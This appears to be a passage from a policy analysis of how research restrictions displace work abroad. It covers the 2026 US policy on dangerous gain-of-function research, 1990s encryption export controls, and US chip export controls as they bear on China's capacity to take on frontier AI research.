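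To be banned, research must have an outcome on the list and also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals. This second condition could exempt work like the MERS mouse models, which change the species a virus can infect, but scientists have to judge in advance whether their research meets it. Delarosa, Sharkey and Hollo (2025), in *Ethical criteria for self-identifying societal risk associated with dangerous gain-of-function research*, point out that an earlier federal review gave such judgements to a multidisciplinary board, whereas the 2025 order relied heavily on each institution's biosafety committee.

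The 2026 policy partly restores outside review. Scientists must state in writing whether their proposed research is dangerous or might be. If it might be, and an agency is considering funding it, the proposal goes to a single independent body of experts in fields from microbiology to law enforcement. The body should normally make a recommendation within 90 days, or 30 in an emergency. It can approve only projects that it expects to stay outside the policy's definition of dangerous research. It may also audit up to a quarter of the statements that work was not covered.

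A scientist whose experiment unexpectedly produces a banned result must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Anyone who fails to recognise or report such a result can lose current federal funding and become ineligible for life science grants for up to five years. The government may also treat one researcher's violation as a violation by the whole university. These penalties give universities a strong reason to stop work that the policy permits, especially because Schuerger and colleagues found that researchers often can't predict whether a genetic change will strengthen or weaken a pathogen. The stem cell policy led to the same kind of caution, although the penalties it threatened were much vaguer.

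Researchers can still get around the ban with private money. A university that receives federal life science funding must check all its research against the definitions and report annually on dangerous work funded by others, but the policy doesn't forbid that work. The policy only strongly encourages companies with no federal funding to adopt similar checks, and warns that failing to do so may affect their eligibility for federal money later. It acknowledges that stopping all such research would need a new law. It also doesn't apply to purely computational work, including designing new pathogens on a computer, unless a listed foreign partner takes part.

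The rules on foreign work go further than those of 2014. Agencies may not fund any life science research in a country of concern, or research abroad by a listed institution or person, even if it does not involve pathogens. Other foreign laboratories must meet American safety standards. These rules prevent American money from paying for work that US restrictions push abroad. They do not affect experiments funded by a foreign government, and when they end a partnership, American agencies also lose a way to see what the foreign laboratory is doing.

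The review body was due by 18 October 2026, and the agencies' guidance and list of foreign institutions by 17 November. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* therefore gives mid-November as the start date, but another passage of the policy gives agencies until January 2027 to issue their guidance, so the start date is unclear. Universities have until 16 January 2027 to set up their own review committees. The 2025 suspensions continue until both the guidance and the review body are in place. As of early December 2026, there was no public account of the review body's decisions or of any suspended project restarting.

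NIH has also restricted a related kind of research. In October it revived a network that studies emerging diseases, but banned it from looking for new viruses in wildlife. Researchers said the ban conflicted with the network's purpose, according to *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026), a summary by the Society of Environmental Journalists. Collecting a virus that already exists in nature isn't one of the seven outcomes, though critics worry that it brings unknown pathogens into laboratories.

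### Which experiments count as dangerous

The term "gain of function" causes some of the confusion. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* (Warmbrod, Montague and Gronvall, 2021) traces its use in policy to the two bird flu projects. Officials later applied it to coronavirus experiments, and no single definition is widely accepted. Geneticists also use the term for any mutation that gives a gene a new or stronger effect, including mutations that cause cancer.

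Godbold and colleagues found little overlap between the two uses. They collected every PubMed paper with "gain of function" in its title or abstract, sorted the papers with software and reviewed the likely ones by hand.

| Stage | Papers |
|---|---|
| Used the term | 20,099 |
| Concerned human genes and mentioned no microbe | 14,750 |
| Appeared to concern dangerous research | 145 |
| Of these, reported experiments | 86 |
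| Of the experiments, studied drug resistance | 47 |
| Of the other 39, met the criteria for dangerous work | 15 |

The 15 papers are less than 0.1% of the total, but that share doesn't measure how much pathogen research is dangerous, because most of the 20,099 papers have nothing to do with pathogens and most scientists who do dangerous work don't use the term "gain of function". Godbold and colleagues also found 62 papers in which researchers had moved a gene linked to disease from one microbe into another. Most of these met the definition of dangerous work, yet only 12 used the term in the title or abstract. A regulator who searched for it would find thousands of harmless papers and miss most of the relevant ones.

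The figure of 15 also depends on excluding drug resistance, one of the seven outcomes. In most of the 47 resistance papers, scientists studied mutations in naturally occurring microbes. Godbold and colleagues single out only five as different, including some in which researchers deliberately produced resistant strains. An official who counted all 47 would get 62 dangerous papers instead of 15. NIH appears to have used a similarly broad reading when it suspended the tuberculosis grants.

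A literal reading of gain-of-function limits can make tuberculosis research less safe. Scientists often study a tuberculosis gene by putting it into *Mycobacterium smegmatis*, a related bacterium that rarely makes people ill. If the altered bacterium survives better inside human cells, it has gained a harmful function, although it is still much safer to handle than the tuberculosis bacterium. Godbold and colleagues describe such experiments as formally "dangerous" but done for rational reasons. A laboratory that could not do them might have to use the tuberculosis bacterium instead.

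Specialists also disagree about individual cases. The reviewers disagreed on about a third of the 22 virus papers they assessed, even though they had the finished results. A university committee has to decide from a proposal, before anyone knows what the experiment will produce.

### Is the research worth the risk?

Supporters of stricter rules argue that a few experiments could cause a global disaster and have produced little of practical use. Some papers GAO reviewed make this argument about the bird flu and bat coronavirus studies, which did not lead directly to any approved vaccine or drug. One expert told GAO that companies develop vaccines against threats found in nature, and that a dangerous mutation made in a laboratory may never occur there. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) justified the policy's ban by citing the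 danger to American lives.

Virologists reply that this is too narrow a test of usefulness, because a vaccine draws on years of earlier research that was not aimed at a product. The ferret studies identified mutations that could help H5N1 spread between mammals, and health agencies now watch for similar mutations in the strain infecting American dairy cattle. By December 2025, that strain had caused 41 confirmed human cases linked to dairy herds. GAO's eight experts split evenly on whether gain-of-function research of concern had helped to produce vaccines and treatments. Seven agreed that it had added to scientific knowledge, and seven agreed that it carried risks.

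*Virology under the Microscope*, a defence of the field by virologists, accepts that some experiments are too risky to do and that there must be a way to prevent them. It argues that the vast majority of virology could not create a pandemic threat, and that the exceptions already faced strict oversight. The claim of strict oversight is hard to check against the four referrals since 2018 because, according to GAO, the department had not published enough about how it reviewed risks. Allen Segal of ASM told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting research.

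The two sides disagree less about the wording of the 2026 policy. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford University, has long called for tighter control of risky pathogen research, but thinks agencies could apply this policy too loosely or too strictly. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, believes the policy's purpose is to discourage infectious disease research in general. Both comments appear in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Pandemic risk is a good reason to stop a few experiments on viruses that spread quickly through the air, but not to suspend tuberculosis grants, which made up about half of those NIH stopped in 2025.

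## US export controls on encryption in the 1990s

Encryption software is easier to produce abroad than a modified virus. Anyone with the right mathematical training can write it on an ordinary computer, and others can then copy it for free. In the 1990s the United States nevertheless restricted exports of strong encryption, while letting Americans make, sell and use any kind at home.

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The US government classed it as a munition, like missiles and explosives, because armies had long used codes and American intelligence agencies depended on reading foreign messages. According to *Export Controls* (1996), part of a National Research Council study of encryption policy, the government wanted to delay the spread of strong encryption abroad and monitor what American companies were developing. Senior intelligence officials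 accepted that they would gradually lose access to foreign messages whatever they did.

### What counted as an export

An encryption key is a string of bits, and an attacker with no better method can try every possible key. Each extra bit doubles the work. From 1992, companies could easily export mass-market software with 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values. By January 1996, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had found such a key in eight days using one $83,000 computer. Testing every 40-bit key on that computer would have taken 15 days. At the same speed, testing every 56-bit key would take about 2,700 years.

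The same export rule set a 512-bit limit on the much longer numbers that two computers use to agree on a key. Banks could usually export stronger products, and the government exempted software that only checks a user's identity. The committee found no analysis behind the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise.

Under the US rules, "export" included releasing encryption technology to a foreigner inside the United States, according to *Easy Guide to Encryption Export Controls* (Denning and Baugh, 1999). Academics were unsure whether they could teach a cryptography course with foreign students in the room. The State Department let people export Bruce Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography*, which had pages of working code, but not a disk containing the same code. The committee saw some logic in this, because typing in the code takes effort and introduces mistakes.

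The committee found that officials seldom enforced the rules on sharing knowledge, but there were alarming exceptions. Prosecutors investigated Philip Zimmermann, who wrote a free encryption program called PGP, after someone else posted it online. They dropped the case in January 1996 without bringing charges.

### The growth of foreign encryption

The best-known evidence that encryption development was growing abroad is a count of products by Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues. For *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (1999), they updated an earlier survey by searching the web and asking specialists for examples.

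| | December 1997 | May 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign encryption products | 656 | 805 |
| Countries producing them | 29 | 35 |
| Products from Britain | 119 | 139 |
| Products from Germany | 76 | 104 |
| Products from Japan | 6 | 18 |

At least 167 of the 805 products used methods that support keys longer than 56 bits. Hoffman and colleagues judged foreign products to be, on average, about as good as American ones.

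The survey took three weeks, and some of the money came from Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that campaigned against the controls. The search probably missed many products. It may also have exaggerated recent growth, since any product the earlier survey had missed would look new. Counting products also gives a program with ten users the same weight as one with ten million. In 1998 findings that Hoffman and colleagues reprint, a group of government advisers warned that counting foreign products did not accurately measure the controls' effect.

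The advisers' example of Brokat, a German company, is more informative. American web browsers sold abroad used 40-bit keys, which German banks considered too weak, so Brokat sold the banks software with stronger encryption. About four years after its founding, it had 250 employees and half the European market for internet banking software. Encryption brought in at most 10% of its revenue, so the controls had helped a foreign competitor enter a much larger business.

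American companies also moved work abroad. Hoffman and colleagues report that PGP, RSA and Sun bought foreign expertise and kept it overseas so that they could ship products from countries with looser rules. RSA also announced that it would fund Chinese government scientists to develop new encryption software. Companies could also lawfully sell a foreign partner the code for a product without encryption and let the partner add the encryption. The advisers concluded that arrangements between American companies and foreign suppliers had built up encryption skills in Germany, Switzerland, Canada, Russia and Israel.

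### How much the controls caused

Foreign companies had many reasons besides US export controls to develop encryption. Internet commerce was growing quickly, and engineers from many countries had agreed on a common standard for secure connections, which companies everywhere were building into products. Most of Japan's new products came from Mitsubishi, which had its own encryption method. When the US government asked for designs for a new national encryption standard in 1997, 10 of the 15 candidates came from abroad, and a Belgian design won. The advisers also expected some foreign customers to prefer suppliers in their own countries even without American controls.

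Hoffman and colleagues wrote that this was "not a case of the technology slipping away from the United States", because the expertise already existed in many places. But the controls were decades old by then and may have encouraged some of that expertise. Their age also means there is no period before the restriction to compare with.

Foreign software that only checks identity could serve as a control group, because American companies could export such software freely. If foreign encryption products had multiplied much faster than foreign identity-checking products, the controls would be a likely reason. Hoffman and colleagues didn't make this comparison. Estimating the leakage share would also require knowing how much American companies would have sold without the controls, and the National Research Council committee could not estimate the size of the affected market to within a factor of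 100. The cases of Brokat, RSA and the others show that displacement happened, but not that it explains most of the growth.

### The government's case for delay

The government could still get much of what it wanted even if some encryption development moved to other countries. Intelligence agencies lose far more when ordinary software encrypts everything by default than when a few foreign experts use strong encryption. Supporters of the controls pointed out that much of the foreign traffic agencies intercepted was still unencrypted.

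The committee agreed that the controls had slowed the use of encryption worldwide. American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales, and most could not freely sell strong encryption abroad. Foreign companies had not filled the gap, because they mainly sold separate security programs, which are less convenient than encryption built into software people already use. A government study published in 1996 had found no general-purpose foreign software with encryption built in.

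The United States offers a rough comparison, since Americans could legally use any encryption they wanted. Few did, which suggests that lack of interest explains part of the low use abroad. But the controls also led companies to sell weaker products at home, so this comparison would understate the delay. The committee thought that lack of interest and the controls probably both mattered, and it did not estimate how long the delay was. It also noted that major powers made their own encryption, some of it practically unbreakable, which American export rules could not prevent.

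### What researchers gave up

Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether publishing an encryption method called Snuffle required a licence. The department answered that Bernstein would need one to export the academic paper, the computer code or a set of instructions in English. It withdrew its claim over the paper in June 1995, after Bernstein sued. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, found that the later version of the rules violated the constitutional right to free speech. Under those rules, officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds of national security or foreign policy, the president could take as long as he liked over a referred application, and no court could review the final decision.

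The ruling had little immediate effect. A lower court's order against the rules was already on hold, and the appeals court withdrew its opinion a few months later so that a larger panel could rehear the case.

Several researchers gave sworn statements supporting Bernstein. The *Declaration of Matt Blaze*, by a scientist at AT&T, describes a 1993 project with a Greek researcher in New York to protect internet messages from eavesdropping and forgery. The two could not legally exchange code, so they dropped the experimental part of their work. On the advice of company lawyers, Blaze also did not post online a program for protecting stored files, and he could not give example programs to a university class with foreign students.

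The *Declaration of Michael Paul Johnson* describes a stronger reaction. Johnson, a security consultant, had released a free encryption program and sent a copy to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The agency replied that Americans could use the program but that the rules restricted its export. Johnson could not recall the copies already in circulation, feared losing a job that required a security clearance, and stopped publishing on cryptography. When Johnson later tried to write an exportable program, officials refused to say in advance what they would allow. The programming took about two weeks, but getting approval took more than a year, and the NSA made Johnson cut the key to 32 bits. In the meantime, programmers outside the United States released competing products.

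The *Declaration of Bruce Schneier* reports that the publisher of his book *Applied Cryptography* had planned to include a disk of code but decided that the legal risk was too high. Anyone could already download code for one of the book's main methods from sites in five other countries.

The rules had a chilling effect on Johnson and the publisher, who both gave up activities that were legal within the United States. Blaze's difficulties, however, came largely from what the rules prohibited. Bernstein's side collected these statements to win a lawsuit, so they don't show how common such experiences were, and nobody has measured how much research the controls prevented. The lost research probably mattered for security, because nobody can prove that a practical encryption system is safe, and specialists come to trust one only after many outsiders have tried to break it. In 1994, for example,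 Blaze found a flaw in a system that the government had designed with the NSA's expertise.

### Why the controls loosened

At the end of 1996 President Bill Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions rules to the Commerce Department. The main relaxation came on 14 January 2000. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), the new system required a review of each product before sale, simpler reports after export, and licences for strong encryption going to foreign governments, armed forces and countries of concern.

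Several pressures had built up by the time the government announced its new policy. Business customers abroad increasingly insisted on strong encryption, and foreign companies could supply it. In 1998 a purpose-built machine costing about $250,000 had broken a 56-bit key, so the slightly longer keys the government had begun to allow were too weak for valuable secrets. The Senate Commerce Committee had approved a bill to loosen the controls, and the government had lost the Bernstein appeal four months before the announcement. The order of events doesn't show which of these was decisive.

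### Weak keys that outlasted the controls

The export limits had already weakened security inside the United States. Making and supporting two versions of a product is expensive, so companies often sold the weaker, exportable version to everybody. Netscape offered a strong version of its web browser in American shops, but far more Americans used the weaker version they could download. The FBI told the committee that the controls might well have slowed the spread of encryption at home.

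Some companies and universities also removed security features that the rules allowed. Kerberos, a system for checking users' identities, included a small amount of code for keeping messages secret. To avoid falling under the export rules, most sites that distributed it removed all the encryption code, including the part that checked identities. Apparently no one had asked officials whether a version with only the identity check would be exempt.

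The most lasting damage came from software that supported both strong and export-grade keys. After the government relaxed the rules, many developers kept the weak option so that new programs could still connect to old ones. In March 2015 researchers disclosed FREAK, a flaw that let an attacker make some secure connections fall back to export-grade keys. Two months later, *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015) described Logjam, a similar flaw in another common method of agreeing on keys. The attack worked against 80% of the web servers that still accepted export-grade keys of this kind. It exploited 512-bit keys, the maximum length in the 1992 export rule.

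Developers share the blame, since they had 15 years to remove the weak option, but they would have had little reason to build it without the export rules. This harm belongs in S, the term in the net gain formula for the safety benefit that a restriction destroys. The harm was still growing long after the benefit of delay had ended.

### Work that needs only skill and a computer

The committee warned that foreign competitors were more likely to emerge in software than in manufacturing because software requires less capital, and that a single country with weak controls could produce one. A government can't keep software development at home by restricting equipment, because the equipment is widely available. Delaying the first foreign version also helps less than it would in manufacturing, because software costs almost nothing to copy.

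The American controls had an effect because few companies could build encryption into software that millions of people used, and most of those companies were American. This gave the government some power over how quickly encryption spread, but very little over whether foreigners could develop it. Frontier AI has a stronger bottleneck because it needs large numbers of scarce chips. A new training method that researchers can write down and test on ordinary computers is much more like the encryption algorithm Snuffle, and export controls would probably do little to keep it in one country.

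## US chip export controls and the capacity of other countries to take on frontier AI research

Training a frontier AI model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. If the United States restricted frontier research at home, how much could move abroad would depend heavily on which other countries could get enough chips. China is the best test case, because the US government has tried to keep the most advanced chips from Chinese companies since 2022.

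### The controls and their gaps

The Commerce Department first restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. It has since expanded the controls, with some reversals, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the latest rule by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The most ambitious version, issued in January 2025 at the end of the Biden administration, would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and controlled exports of some models' weights, the trained parameters that determine how a model behaves. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce this rule, and in November 2026 it repealed most of the rule, including the control on weights.

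The controls applied to the physical chips, so a Chinese company could lawfully rent chips that stayed in another country. In October 2026 ServerNews, a Russian technology site citing the South China Morning Post, estimated that such rentals gave China access to computing power equivalent to about 1 million H100s, and forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The H100 is an older Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power.

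Parekh (2026), a newsletter article in *AI*, summarises reports in The Information and The New York Times that Moonshot AI, one of China's leading developers, got the vast majority of its Nvidia computing from data centres outside China and relied on it to train its Kimi K3 model. Renting computing abroad became more popular after the United States cracked down on chip smuggling about a year earlier. The controls pushed Chinese AI development to Southeast Asia, where it ran on the same American chips.

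A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s by the rule's own measure of chip speed. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the government sees a higher risk that buyers there will pass them on (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). It is too early to know how well the rule will work.

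Meanwhile, the US government had loosened another part of the controls. In January 2026 it began considering applications to sell China the H200, a more advanced chip than the H100, and it approved sales to ten Chinese companies. Beijing then restricted imports to reduce the country's dependence on American technology. In November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese approval, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia has since stopped shipping them, without saying why. China's current chip shortage is therefore partly a result of its own government's import restrictions, not just the American controls.

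### How much computing power China has

Huawei is China's largest designer of AI chips, and its data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest in the country. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the data centre's capacity. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images, worked out how much electricity the buildings could use, and used Huawei's sales figures to judge which chips were probably inside.

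Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the Chinese site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, or about 3% to 12% across the interval. Epoch AI found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, which it projects will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

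The table compares these quantities. The figures for Colossus 2 and Huawei's total sales are calculated from Cottier and Bye's estimates. The H200 rows treat that chip as equal to an H100 because its main advantage over the H100 is in memory.

| | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1.1 million |
| Foreign computing rented by Chinese companies, 2026 | 1 million |
| All Ascend 910C chips (Huawei's main AI chip) sold by March 2026 | 690,000 |
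| H200s waiting in Hong Kong | 600,000 |
| Horinger | 81,000 |
| H200s received by each of several Chinese companies | 10,000 |

Rented chips provided more computing power than all the 910Cs Huawei had sold. If the new rule holds, it will remove more capacity than Huawei can quickly replace.

Estimates of the national gap vary widely. Epoch AI's *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much computing power as Huawei. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, says that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, it would produce less than half as much as Nvidia, which implies a gap of more than 200 times. Part of the difference between the estimates may arise because the 200-fold figure compares Huawei's earlier production with Nvidia's future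 production.

A Huawei executive said in 2025 that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Huawei has an interest in customers believing this, and the production estimates suggest otherwise.

One of Huawei's main constraints is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in the supply of usable memory to narrow from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese factories increase production. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times, because Huawei is limited to older manufacturing processes. China has plenty of electricity, which *In the AI race with the US, this is the one* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes as its advantage in the race. Plentiful power makes it affordable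 to run less efficient chips, but it can't otherwise make up for missing ones.

Cottier and Bye attribute Huawei's lag in chip performance and efficiency to the export controls. This is plausible, because the controls cover the equipment needed to make better chips. But the controls also removed Huawei's strongest competitor from much of its home market. Nobody can know how many chips Huawei would have sold if Chinese companies could have bought Nvidia's best, and China's decision to hold back the H200s suggests it would have supported a domestic industry even without the controls. The controls probably reduced China's total computing power while increasing the share that comes from Chinese chips.

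### What the Chinese chips are used for

Huawei's chips are already good enough to run models for the public. In December 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on them, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). The Chinese business newspaper 第一财经 reports that this system handles large-scale user traffic (*DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码*, 2026). Other companies can now copy this code.

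Training a new model is harder than running an existing one, because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, described the software for Chinese chips as buggy, unstable and badly documented. Epoch AI expected Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for several years, but noted that they could use Chinese ones at a higher cost.

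Some Chinese companies already seem to be training models on Chinese chips. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 of them. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* treats that claim as needing technical scrutiny. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* also reports that Chinese chips have begun to power training runs.

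### Why the gap between the models is smaller

In internal discussions in October 2026, DeepSeek researchers put the best Chinese models three to six months behind the best American ones, according to Parekh. That gap is surprisingly small, given that China's main chip designer produces perhaps a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's computing power. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, made a similar point with older figures. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems had fallen from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, and Abiri concluded that no country can keep a lead in AI for long.

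Rented and smuggled chips explain some of this, and better training methods may explain more. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in models' capabilities. Anthropic, the American company where Kaplan is chief science officer, trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, who co-founded Anthropic with Kaplan and others, said that better methods let a model reach a higher level with the same computing power or less, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (*AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法*, 2026).

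Chinese data centres could manage a run of this size. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a large training run might achieve a third of that. With 81,000 H100-equivalents, 10²⁶ operations would take

10²⁶ ÷ (81,000 × 10¹⁵ × ⅓) ≈ 3.7 million seconds,

or about 43 days. This rough calculation assumes that Huawei's software works well and that the whole site is free for one run. It suggests that a site with 7% of Colossus 2's capacity would be large enough to train most of Anthropic's 2026 models, if its owner knew Anthropic's methods. A company with only 10,000 H200s would need nearly a year.

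backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called Anthropic's figure "really bad news" for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large groups of chips. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" Claude models need not include the strongest ones. Nesov guessed that Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that newer methods could cut this to 10²⁶. At Horinger, the older method would take about four months. Nesov's numbers are guesses, but the distinction is important, because a restriction would presumably target the most capable models and not the typical ones.

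Researchers also need chips for more than the final training run, because they find better methods by running many experiments. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, calculates that its spending is growing fourfold every year. A company that could progress on algorithms alone would have little reason to spend that much.

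Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which progress in AI software is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45.

A laboratory abroad with as much research labour as an American one but only 7% of the computing power would progress at 0.07^0.45, or about 30%, of the American rate. The 0.45 exponent is an assumption, so the 30% is only an illustration. Tadepalli concludes that restricting computing power for research would slow progress more than one would expect from AI's own contribution to the research.

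Some methods also work much better at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that saves 10% on a small training run but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A foreign group that learned the technique but lacked the chips for large runs would gain little from it.

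Kaplan's account is therefore more compatible with the case for chip controls than it first appears. A shortage of chips limits how quickly a laboratory can discover new methods and how far it can push them, but does much less to prevent it from repeating, a few months later, what someone else has shown to be possible.

### Copying without many chips

The easiest way to get a capable model is to download one with open weights. Adapting it takes a small fraction of the computing power needed to train it from scratch. A restriction on future research doesn't remove the copies people already have. If a government stopped American companies from improving such a model, developers elsewhere could continue from the last published version. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, so much of this work could start from a Chinese model anyway.

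A second method is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The weaker developer needs access to the stronger model, usually through an ordinary paid account, but doesn't need to know how it works. Anthropic and OpenAI began policing distillation much more aggressively in September 2026, according to Parekh. Chinese researchers say the companies' newest models put a statistical fingerprint in their text and give worse answers to suspicious accounts. In the same October discussions, the DeepSeek researchers estimated that the American lead could grow to nine months if these measures stopped distillation completely. That would mean distillation shortens their lag by three to six months, but the estimate is informal and comes from people arguing about their own prospects.

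The gap of three to six months shows how quickly Chinese developers can follow when someone else is ahead. If the United States halted frontier research, they would soon have no stronger American model to distil and fewer new American results to copy. Their progress might then slow, much as Chinese scientists' work suffered when collaboration with Americans became harder after 2018. Such a slowdown would be the opposite of leakage, because a restriction on American research would also have slowed research in China.

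Knowledge would still spread abroad through published methods and researchers who move. This may be the most important channel if Kaplan is right about algorithms, because a few people leaving an American laboratory could take methods worth more than a shipment of chips. But those researchers would then compete for chips with everyone already working there. Losing access to chips can also drive people out of the field. One researcher at a leading Chinese technology company told The Information that, after the November rule, he and many colleagues were thinking of giving up AI training.

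### How much could move

History gives reasons to doubt that a whole research field would relocate. AI Impacts argues in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and that when regulation destroys one of these clusters, the cluster typically doesn't reappear in another country. After regulation made new American nuclear plants uneconomical, other countries kept building reactors, but mostly to designs from before 1970. China's experimental molten salt reactor produces 2 megawatts, while the American one it follows produced 7 megawatts in the 1960s. AI Impacts thinks it is much easier to stop innovation than to stop other countries from copying what already exists.

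These examples come from a search for technologies that people had successfully held back, so they can't show how often restrictions fail. AI Impacts also accepts that AI research is easier to do remotely than most other research, and that a finished system is easy to send abroad. The bigger difference is that AI already has a second research cluster, in China. Chinese laboratories could expand to take over some of the work of American laboratories, without China having to attract the American laboratories themselves.

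Chip supply limits how much frontier AI research other countries could take on. Somala and Bye estimate that Huawei's output is about 4% of Nvidia's. If American frontier research used a fifth of Nvidia's chips, a made-up figure for illustration, Huawei's entire output would be enough for only a fifth of that research. But very little of that output is free. In September 2026, Huawei shelved its plans to sell AI chips abroad because it could not meet demand in China (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). If Chinese laboratories already use every chip they can get, most of what they do after an American restriction is work they would have done anyway, so it doesn't count towards the leakage share.

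Europe and the Gulf states have large data centre projects but depend on the same American-designed chips, and Huawei's decision means they can't easily switch to Chinese ones. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule keeps a provision that extends US controls to certain foreign-made chips anywhere in the world. The rule also restores licence requirements for a group of countries that includes Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The US government could therefore prevent much of the relocation to these places.

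The present US rules are meant to keep computing power away from China, not to stop American companies from moving research abroad. The new licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries exempts qualifying companies with American headquarters, as long as the exporter reports the shipment. An American AI company that wanted to escape a research ban at home might therefore be able to train its models in Malaysia with Nvidia chips, unless the ban also covered what American companies do abroad. A ban at home could also free up chips for foreign buyers. For work that needs many chips, the leakage share is probably low if the government combines a domestic restriction with export controls that apply to its own companies, but it could be much higher without those controls. For work on algorithms, it could be high either way.

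### Are other places less careful?

Whether leakage makes a restriction counterproductive also depends on m, the risk of a project abroad relative to the same project at home. People who warn about displacement usually assume that m is well above 1, but the evidence on AI does not support any particular value.

One reason is that outsiders know little about safety practice even in the United States. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says at the start that the world can't see what happens inside AI companies. The company proposes to publish how much of its research AI does, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. It also plans to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. This would be a real improvement, but the plan is voluntary and covers only Anthropic,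 which could change it.

Countries are also hard to rank by their legal duties on AI safety. The European Union has binding safety requirements for the most capable models, whereas in the United States such duties come mainly from a few states, so moving a project from Texas to France could make it safer. China's 2023 rules on generative AI required companies to carry out a security assessment before offering the public a service that could influence opinion, but exempted research that companies did not release. These rules were mainly about what a model tells its users, so they are weak evidence of how carefully a company handles a dangerous model before release. In the Gulf, safety would depend largely on who ran the project. An American company working there might keep the same staff and procedures, and the US government could attach safety conditions to its chip licences.

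The level of care at home can change. Abiri argues that American politicians and companies use the fear of losing to China to justify removing safeguards, and that Chinese policy faces the same pressure. If so, a restriction that slowed the leading country could lower m by making its rivals less hurried, or raise it by convincing them that they had a chance to overtake.

The usual way to estimate m would be to compare accident rates, but frontier AI has no long record of serious accidents reported consistently across countries. Companies' published safety policies are easier to compare, but they show what companies have promised, not how often things go wrong, and a company that publishes nothing may be careless or just secretive.

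Risk also depends on what a project produces. A laboratory with fewer chips will probably build a weaker model, which can do less harm. If the laboratory is three times as likely to have an accident but its models can do only a third of the damage, m is 1. Publishing a model's weights raises the risk, because users can remove its safeguards and the developer can't withdraw it. A Chinese project that releases its weights could be riskier than a more capable American one that doesn't, even if both teams tested their models equally well.

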